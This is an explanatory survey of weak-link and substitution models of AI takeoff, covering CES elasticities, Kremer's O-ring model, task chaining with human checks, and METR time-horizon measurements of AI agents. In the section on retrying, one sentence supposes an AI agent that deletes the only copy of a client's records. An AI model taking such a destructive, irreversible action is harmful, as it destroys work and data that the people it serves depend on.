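# Weakest-Link versus Substitutable Capabilities in Models of AI Takeoff

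## What does it mean for AI progress to be held back by its weakest part?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing some valuable work to far exceeding people at nearly all of it. Researchers disagree about how fast this would happen. Much of the disagreement is over a question that isn't specific to AI, namely how much a production process improves when some of its parts improve enormously and others barely improve. Some researchers expect the slow parts to limit overall improvement, while others expect the abundance of what AI does well to make up for what it does badly.

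Authors measure takeoff in different ways. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures the time from human-level AI, which is roughly Davidson's endpoint, to superintelligence. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, a definition included in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). By Davidson's measure, takeoff is incomplete while even one cognitive task still needs a person, but Christiano's depends only on output, which might soar while people still do a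 few tasks.

A task is a unit of work that a person or machine must do to produce an output. A weak link is a task, ability or input that limits the output when its level is low, however good the others are. The economist Charles Jones uses computers as an example. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but somebody must still decide which matrix to invert. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) compares this to a car in which some parts could withstand 300 miles per hour and others could not.

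Many standard growth models take the opposite approach and treat research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI system equal a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a more defensible version, in which progress depends on the "strongest link" rather than the weakest. There may be several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments or designing much better ones, and only one has to work.

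*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to weak links. But an optimist can accept the whole weak-link argument and still expect machines to take over the weak links soon.

### Four levels

The question arises at four levels:

- **Abilities.** One AI system has many of them, such as recalling facts, planning and noticing its own mistakes, and a long assignment may draw on them all.
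- **Job steps.** Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it.
- **Research inputs.** AI research uses thinking, human or artificial, together with data and the computing power for experiments.
- **The economy.** Here programmers, electricians, nurses and everyone else contribute to the total.

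The weakest part may limit a single firm more than it limits the whole economy. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a firm needs every step and cannot make up for a lack of one with more of another. Yet they show that, under further assumptions, many such firms together form an economy in which inputs can partly replace one another. The idea goes back to the economist Hendrik Houthakker in 1955 and depends on firms using inputs in different proportions. When one input becomes cheap, the firms that use it most can expand while others shrink, so the economy changes its mix of inputs even though no single firm can.

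Flexibility at one level may also not carry over to the level above. Even if AI systems had no weak abilities, research might still run short of other things. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists data, experiments and computing power among the possible bottlenecks, but finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming. For the same reason, it is risky to apply an estimate from one level to another. Forethought recounts an argument that applied an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead estimate the trade-off between computing power and thinking from data on four AI laboratories.

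### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe the strength of weak links with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a number for how easily more of one input replaces another. If the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, a producer who minimises costs changes the ratio in which it uses them by about σ%. The production formula that keeps this number constant is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For two equally weighted inputs, K and L, output Y is:

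Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Some authors report ρ (rho) instead of σ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −0.4 means a σ of about 0.7. In the table, each input starts at one unit, which gives one unit of output, and then only L increases.

| σ | ρ | Output when L rises 100-fold | Output when L rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | unlimited |
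| 2 | 0.5 | 30.25 | unlimited |
| ∞ | 1 | 50.5 | unlimited |

When σ = 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so the scarcer one alone determines output. Economists call this a Leontief function. When σ is between 0 and 1, the inputs are complements. Adding more of the abundant input raises output a little, but output approaches a ceiling, and it is zero if either input is missing. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, there is no ceiling, but output is still zero if either input is missing. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and production can continue if one is missing. When σ is infinite, their contributions add up.

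The limit on output varies widely across values of σ below 1. Forethought calculates this limit for two equally weighted inputs at several values of ρ. In terms of σ, unlimited amounts of one input raise output 4-fold when σ is about 0.67, 32-fold at about 0.83 and 1,024-fold at about 0.91. A modest error in measuring σ near 1 can therefore make a tight limit look like one that hardly matters for years.

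When an input becomes cheaper and more plentiful, its share of total income falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1, so changes in that share give a hint about σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) notes that computers' share of income in American private business fell from around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power grew enormously. That fits computers being complements to other inputs, but the evidence is about past computers, not AI systems that choose their own matrices.

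The value of σ also changes the order in which milestones arrive. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, defines "adequacy" as the point when machines alone can just barely produce a sector's output, and "parity" as the point when removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people. Cunningham's survey includes both. If σ is 1 or less, machines alone produce nothing as long as there is any task that only people can do. Machines therefore reach adequacy only once they can do every task, and parity cannot come first as long as people can still do every task themselves. If σ is above 1, machines reach adequacy as soon as they can do any task.

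"Bottleneck" is a broader term than "weak link". The economist Pascual Restrepo, as restated in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task does too, or when one more unit of it becomes valuable without limit. Tasks with σ = 1 meet this definition even though they don't cap output.

### Two meanings of "substitute"

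A machine replacing a person at a task is different from one task's output replacing another's, but people often conflate the two when arguing about AI. For example, an AI system may draft a contract in place of a lawyer, but even ten thousand drafted contracts do not replace the meeting at which the two sides agree.

In most models of AI and growth, machines can replace people within a task, but tasks cannot easily replace one another. Jones and Tonetti add what machines and workers contribute to each task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper, and then combine the tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3. Tadepalli models AI research the same way, with computing power in place of machines. A demonstration that AI can do a programmer's work is therefore evidence about who performs a task and gives no reason to change σ between tasks.

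The measured elasticity between capital and labour also mixes the two meanings. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks that are already automated and also automate new tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat this elasticity as an upper bound on σ between tasks.

Even within a task, perfect replacement is a strong assumption. Tadepalli treats an AI that does a task extremely well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost, and concedes that the objection about the first-year students applies here too. The assumption is easier to accept for one narrow task than for the whole of research.

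### If most of the work became free

How much could output rise if machines made some tasks free and unlimited? Take a large number of equally weighted tasks, with people doing all of them and spreading their time evenly. Write y for the amount of each task and set it to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1. The CES function for many tasks is:

Y = [average of y^((σ − 1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ − 1))

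Suppose machines supply a share α (alpha) of the tasks in unlimited amounts. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so these tasks contribute zero to the average, which then depends only on the share 1 − α that people still do.

If workers stay where they were, each remaining task still has y = 1. The average is 1 − α, and output rises by a factor of:

(1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − α) times as much labour as before. That multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − α), and the total factor becomes:

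(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use both expressions, and Tadepalli proves that the one in which workers move between tasks is the upper limit for AI research. Davidson reaches the same limit in two steps, using ρ = −0.5 (σ = 2/3). If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output as long as AI keeps up with them. Unlimited AI work on the automated half could then quadruple output, making it eight times its original level.

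With 95% of tasks automated, the limits are as follows.

| σ | Workers stay | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.61 | 108 | 2,170 |

The figure of 20 in the top row comes from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If programmers can speed up a share α of a program's running time without limit, the whole program runs at most 1/(1 − α) times faster, because the rest takes as long as before. The same formula applies to working time. When 95% of the work takes people no time, the same workforce can produce 20 times as much, but only if everyone moves to the remaining 5%. If no one moves and the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating the 95% adds no output.

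The bottom row uses Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61. The limit with moving workers is more than 2,000 at that value, compared with 72 at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, so two models that both assume weak links can give limits that differ by a factor of 30.

Output may stay far below all of these limits. For example, when σ = 0.5, the limit with moving workers is 400 times the starting level. By Tadepalli's formula, machines that do 19 times as much work as all the people bring output to 20 times its starting level. To bring it to 200 times, half the limit, the machines would have to do 361 times as much work as the people.

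Which column applies depends on how easily people can change work. A translator cannot become an electrician by next week, but a researcher can often switch from writing code to planning experiments. When tasks differ in importance, Jones and Tonetti adjust the formula for workers who don't switch tasks, replacing α with the automated tasks' share of costs before automation. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%.

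Most of the dispute is about σ and how fast the human share of tasks, 1 − α, shrinks. Jones and Tonetti call that speed the automation rate and put it at around 2% a year in American private business since 1950, which halves the human share about every 35 years. The figure is rough because they used a language model to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If workers can move between tasks, the limit on output grows at the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. At an automation rate of 2%, the limit grows 2.9% a year if σ is 0.3 and 4% if σ is 0.5. At a rate of 20%, it grows 29% and 40% a year, with no change in how much the tasks depend on one another. If α ever reaches 1, no human task remains to limit output, whatever σ is.

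## How much can one poor step spoil a whole job?

A CES function accounts for the amounts of inputs but not for mistakes. In many jobs, though, a weak step ruins work that others did well, as when a pharmacist fills a correct prescription with the wrong drug. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of production on this idea and named it after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the O-rings malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. Economists have recently returned to the model because AI systems often do one step of a job very well and the next one badly.

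### Multiplying the steps

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, divides production into n tasks, or steps, and gives each one a quality, q, between 0 and 1. This is the share of the product's full value that survives the step on average. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Mistakes in different steps are independent of one another. Leaving capital aside, expected output is:

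E(Y) = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. Nine of the steps each succeed 99% of the time, and the tenth succeeds 50% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 0.99⁹ × 0.5 = 46% of the time. Perfecting all nine good steps would increase this only to 50%, while raising the poor step to 99% would increase it to 90%.

The product form is a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1. A 1% improvement in any step raises output by 1%, however bad the other steps are. If quality had no upper limit, a step with a q of 2 would fully make up for one with a q of 0.5. The weak link arises only because q cannot exceed 1, so the job can never succeed more often than its worst step does. Charles Jones (2007) gets a similar result in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* by treating inputs as complements, with σ below 1.

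The two routes give different answers for the two ten-step jobs in the table, which treats each q as the amount of an equally weighted input.

| Formula | Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.5 | Ten steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Strict weakest link, σ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| O-ring product | 0.46 | 0.35 |

In the right-hand column, no step stands out as weak, yet the job fails about two times in three. Small faults accumulate in an O-ring process, which is one possible reason AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks.

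Because the steps' success rates multiply, improving one step also helps more when the others are reliable. Raising the poor step from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 45 percentage points to the job's success rate if the other nine are at 0.99, but only 7 points if they are at 0.8. Kremer uses this to explain why firms whose other workers are excellent bid the most for an excellent worker in the last position. For AI, this means that firms have more reason to fix a weak step as machines improve at all the others.

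### When quantity can replace quality

Kremer assumes that a firm can run as many copies of a process as it likes but cannot make up for poor quality inside one copy by adding workers, so two mediocre chefs don't equal one good one. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do equal one excellent one. The distinction matters a great deal for AI because an AI system can often make extra attempts with few resources.

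If an AI system can try the poor step in the ten-step job three times, the attempts fail independently, and someone can always recognise a good result, then the step fails only when all three attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.5³ = 0.125. The step's success rate therefore rises to 0.875, and the job's rises from 46% to 80%, even though the system is no better at any single attempt. With m attempts, the step's success rate is 1 − (1 − q)^m, where q is the success rate of one attempt, so seven attempts at q = 0.5 raise it above 0.99.

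How much repeated attempts help depends heavily on the check. If nobody can tell good attempts from bad and someone picks one at random, the step's chance of success stays at 0.5. A majority vote among three answers to a yes-or-no question doesn't help either when each answer is right half the time. An imperfect check limits how much repetition can help. Suppose the checker accepts every good attempt but also a fifth of the bad ones, and the firm uses the first attempt that passes. Three attempts then raise the chance of success to 0.78, and unlimited attempts raise it only to 0.83. At that point the firm should improve the check. The check must also be quick, since a person who needs an hour to verify each attempt may as well do the step.

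Copies of one AI system are less likely to make independent errors than different people are. For example, a system that lacks some piece of knowledge might always get a step right in half of all cases and always get it wrong in the other half. Its average success rate would be 0.5, and even a thousand attempts at each case would not raise it. Kremer's q would be the same if each attempt were a coin toss, so a measured success rate alone can't show how much repetition would help.

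Retrying also helps only if failed attempts do no lasting damage. A programmer can throw away a bad draft of some code, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a client's records cannot try again. If the first failure ruins the job, the poor step stays at 0.5 however many attempts are allowed. Kremer mentions a partial exception to the rule that extra workers don't help, in which a second pilot can take over if the first one fails. Even this works only if the second pilot acts before the crash.

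Checking earlier reduces how much work must be redone. A firm that can check only the finished product can repeat the whole ten-step job up to three times, which gives an 84% chance of at least one success. This takes about 18 steps of work on average, compared with at most 11 when someone checks the poor step directly. Kremer's example of checking between stages is Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end of such a process because a late mistake destroys more finished work. By the same reasoning, an unreliable AI step does the least harm near the start, with a check right after it.

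### What workers do with the time they save

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add something that Kremer leaves out, a worker with a fixed number of hours to divide among the steps. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. The newsletter writer aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, works through the algebra. The quality of a step done by hand is proportional to the hours spent on it, while a machine offers a fixed quality, θ (theta), at a fixed rent. The worker starts by dividing the hours evenly among n steps, and machines then take over k of them. Output rises if:

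θ > (the worker's original quality) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

If five steps of a ten-step job are automated, the worker can spend twice as long on each remaining step and do it twice as well. The machines then need to be only half as good as the worker was at the automated steps to keep output steady. They need to be 39% as good if one step is automated and 77% as good if nine are.

These thresholds are low because quality here grows with time without limit. In Kremer's version, quality cannot exceed 1. A surgeon who already closes wounds almost perfectly gains little from another hour at it, so a bad machine step elsewhere in the operation would do all the damage that the simple product implies. Extra time should help most where people now rush their work. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and puts more care into strategy.

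Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms automate in jumps even when machines improve smoothly. A simplified example, which ignores the worker's hours, shows why. Without machines, a firm's output is worth 100, and each of two machines would multiply it by 1.5. At a rent of 60 each, renting one machine leaves the firm with 150 − 60 = 90, which is less than it makes with none. Renting both leaves it with 225 − 120 = 105, which is more. Once the rent falls below 62.5, the firm goes straight from no machines to two.

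Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure indices, which rate how many of a job's tasks AI could perform or speed up, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks are complements. The remaining tasks become more valuable, and the worker's income can even rise. Readers often treat a job with 80% exposure as 80% gone, which is a mistake in such cases.

That conclusion is about the value of the remaining work, but the number of jobs also depends on demand. aleximas points out that if ten workers each learn to make ten times as many calculators and customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only one of them. The number of tasks in a job matters too. A management consultant does seven or eight different things and would still be needed if one were automated. A long-haul truck driver mostly drives, so a firm will spend far more to automate driving, which eliminates the driver's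 job, than to automate one of the consultant's tasks. A reader's comment on the essay adds that firms may have little reason to automate a job with many tasks until only one or two are left. The job could then disappear almost overnight, after years in which the people doing it became more valuable.

Stable employment in a job is weak evidence that AI is far from being able to do it. Gans lists data that would test the theory better, including how workers spend their time before and after AI adoption and how good their remaining work becomes.

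### Checking once for several steps

In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm chooses where to check AI's work. A person can do each step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result, retrying until the result is good. The firm can also give AI several adjacent steps, which they call a chain, and check only the output of the last one. The chain's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates, as in Kremer's formula, but a person checks only once per attempt, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by the chain's success rate.

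One of their examples has three steps, with times given here in minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt, including the check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, it should give the first two to a person and only the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds just 26% of the time, but each attempt takes 4 minutes of human time, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore does best to give AI the second step, even though AI fails at it 70% of the time.

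Here quantity again replaces quality, under the same assumptions: a reliable check, independent failures and attempts that do no harm. Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking the end of a chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. That is generous, because someone reading a finished report may have trouble noticing that the AI fetched the wrong data two steps earlier. In the example, the chain still beats the step-by-step arrangement even if checks take longer, up to 9 minutes each.

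The order of steps matters because only neighbouring steps can share a check. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are adjacent, the firm chains them and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Improvements in AI also save time unevenly. In another of their examples, a two-step job takes 14 minutes as long as AI quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. As quality rises to 0.92, the time falls to a little over 10 minutes. Above that level the firm chains both steps, and the time drops to 4 minutes as quality reaches 1. Most of the saving comes from the last small improvement in quality, so slow early gains are a poor guide to later ones.

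Chains also change where one worker should hand over to another. In the model, a firm pays each worker for every skill the job requires, for the whole time the job takes. Splitting a job reduces what the firm pays for skills that aren't being used, but each handover takes time. A worker who only checks the end of a chain needs fewer skills, so it is cheaper both to give that worker more to do and to hand the work on. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

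They tested the theory's claims about chains on two datasets. One is O\*NET, an American database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put them in order. The other is a catalogue from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners recorded, in order, the steps of 525 groups of business processes. To see which steps people give to AI, they used a classification of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

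Steps done with AI cluster. The average run of consecutive steps done with AI is 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. With controls for the type of occupation or activity, a step is 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the step next to it does, while steps two places away make no clear difference. Groups of business processes whose AI-suited steps are more scattered have a smaller share of steps done with AI, even when the share of AI-suited steps is the same. The O\*NET data show no clear effect of this kind.

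These findings are consistent with chaining but do not prove that it happens. The data show which steps involve AI but not whether a person checked the work between them, so some of the clustering may occur only because neighbouring steps are similar. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. An average run of 1.45 steps also means that most runs were a single step. Anthropic published the underlying usage data in 2025, so chains may well have lengthened since then.

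### Designing the weak step out

So far the list of steps has been fixed, but firms can change it. This is the best reply to the O-ring picture, and much of it is already in Kremer's paper. In one version of his model, firms choose how complicated a product to make, and those with less skilled workers choose processes with fewer steps. For example, a manufacturer can build a basic video recorder or one with a timer and a remote control. In the ten-step job, leaving out the poor step would raise the success rate from 46% to 91%. This pays whenever the simpler product is worth more than half as much as the full one.

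A firm can also replace whatever causes the poor step. When McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, it arranged its own production. Kremer notes that a firm that makes its own inputs then has more steps of its own that can fail. Some warehouse operators go further. The "dark warehouses" abroad that aleximas describes were designed for machines from the start, so hardly any step requires a person.

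Redesign is easiest when the weak step is only a means to an end, like the walk between shelves to fetch a parcel for delivery. It is much harder when customers want the step itself, as with the face in a portrait from Rembrandt's workshop, or when the law requires a person to do it, as with a judge's ruling. Kremer adds that a firm cannot easily bypass a poor electricity supply or bad roads, and that trade restrictions can stop it from buying elsewhere.

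A firm can also limit the damage by isolating the poor step. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, find that relying on AI makes decisions more variable, which is a problem when decisions in different parts of an organisation affect one another. A modular organisation, whose parts can work independently, suffers less. A hospital that wants AI to read scans, for example, has to decide who will consult with physicians and who will monitor the AI. Gans describes two options, one broad clinical job or two specialist jobs, and both would change the radiologist's role.

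Demirer and colleagues did not test their predictions about job boundaries because firms have not had AI tools long enough to reorganise around them. They compare AI with steam engines, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains at first and much larger ones once firms had rebuilt production around them.

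## Do AI agents fail on long tasks because of one weak ability?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. On software tasks, agents fail more often the longer the task takes people. The O-ring model could explain this, but its formula is the same whether one weak ability causes most of the failures or many abilities cause a few each. The difference matters for takeoff because, if one ability causes most failures, a single advance could make agents reliable at very long tasks. The evidence favours several weaknesses, which change from one generation of models to the next, although agents' poor judgement of their own work keeps recurring.

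### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR now uses 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays experienced people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) fits this curve to the results:

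p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β (beta) is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, than a set of separate problems. For example, 1,000 one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at once.

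Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 50% horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 since 2023 and every 89 since 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, links the speed-up to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It finds acceleration on three of four measures, including the time horizon, but those three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because software can check their answers.

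METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models. None takes a person much more than 30 hours, and METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that paying one programmer to do a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

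### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a very simple explanation of METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, and any failure ruins the task. This is an O-ring process in which every minute is a step. If the agent gets through one minute with probability s, it gets through t minutes with probability s^t. Write T50 for the 50% time horizon in minutes. By definition, s^T50 = 1/2, so s = 2^(−1/T50), and the chance of completing a task of length t is:

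success = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive material. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of all two-day tasks. Setting the formula equal to another probability, p, gives the horizon for that level of reliability:

Tp = T50 × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to nine minutes.

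Ord's curve fit the 2025 data about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR estimated time horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which is close to the 0.32 that Ord's curve predicts, given how noisy the estimates are. The curve fits human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

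Newer models depart further from the formula. METR's fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Some of this gap may come from the shape of METR's curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

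Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption by letting the failure rate change as a task goes on. The formula, known as a Weibull curve, has one more number, k:

success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

This is Ord's formula when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found that k is below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which puts k at about 0.6 for most agents. The table applies the formula to a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

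| | k = 1 (Ord, 2025) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Success rate on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |

The right-hand column is a reason to distrust the formula for very short tasks, because it implies that a person who can complete half of all 10-hour tasks will fail more than 1% of the time at anything longer than half a second. That is hard to believe. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon from METR's curve is about 20 times as long. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete that reliably.

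### Why the curve leaves the cause open

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate seem to fall as tasks get longer, as Ord pointed out in 2025, so a falling rate doesn't by itself show that agents recover from their mistakes. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within every task, but a higher rate on some kinds of task than on others. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all of the hard kind. Its remaining successes are on the easy kind, where success declines slowly, so the average failure rate seems to fall.

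METR's results show that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could help only with the mixed third. The tasks it always failed probably required something it lacked, though not necessarily the same thing each time.

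Even a perfectly constant failure rate would not show whether an agent has one weakness or several, because the failure rates of independent weaknesses add up. Ten weaknesses that each cause 1% of tasks to fail per hour produce almost the same curve as one weakness that causes 10% to fail per hour. The difference appears only when a developer fixes a weakness. Removing one of ten equal weaknesses lengthens the time horizon by 11%, whereas removing a weakness that causes 90% of failures makes it ten times as long.

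Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use, so several abilities improved together. Hamilton finds that stronger models fail less often overall but do not have a consistently lower k. METR similarly finds that its curve predicts unseen results best when every model has the same β. Models therefore seem to have improved on tasks of all lengths, rather than acquiring one ability that only long tasks need.

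### A long task with nothing to plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate one ability, which they call execution: carrying out a plan correctly when given the plan and all the necessary knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model had to look up a given word's number and add it to a running total.

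All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. The models became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers thought this might be because the conversation was getting long or because it contained the models' own mistakes.

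To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of those answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became. Larger models still had this problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Removing the earlier conversation helped the other models.

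Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could do at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These are all 2025 models, and later ones may do far better.

This is the clearest case of a single weakness holding models back on long tasks, and one change in how models worked largely removed it. It also shows how small gains at each step can produce large gains over a long task. If any mistake ruins the task, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.9% extends the horizon to 693. Rapid growth in time horizons may therefore reflect ordinary progress in reliability.

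The experiment seems to conflict with Hamilton's result, since models that copy their own errors should fail at a rising rate. But the tasks differ, because a coding agent can run its code, see an error message and fix the problem, while Sinha and colleagues counted a task as failed after the first wrong total. METR's averages also mix easy and hard tasks, which could hide a rising failure rate within each task. Sinha and colleagues did find that earlier errors led to later ones in more realistic tests of agents, but they caution that success at adding numbers is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

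### The mistakes change as models improve

Stronger AI agents make different kinds of mistakes from weaker ones, which suggests that no single ability is always the weak link. The technology news site The Decoder describes AA-Briefcase, a 2026 test of 91 office tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several documents. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, fully solved just 3% of the tasks.

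*Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reports a similar change over one model update. On 26 difficult programming tasks, the single-attempt success rate rose from 53% to 71%, and one type of mistake, "mid-run terminal failures", almost vanished. If the whole gain came from eliminating these mistakes, this one weakness had caused nearly two-fifths of the older model's failures. The newer model still failed 29% of the time. The test is small and comes from Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers.

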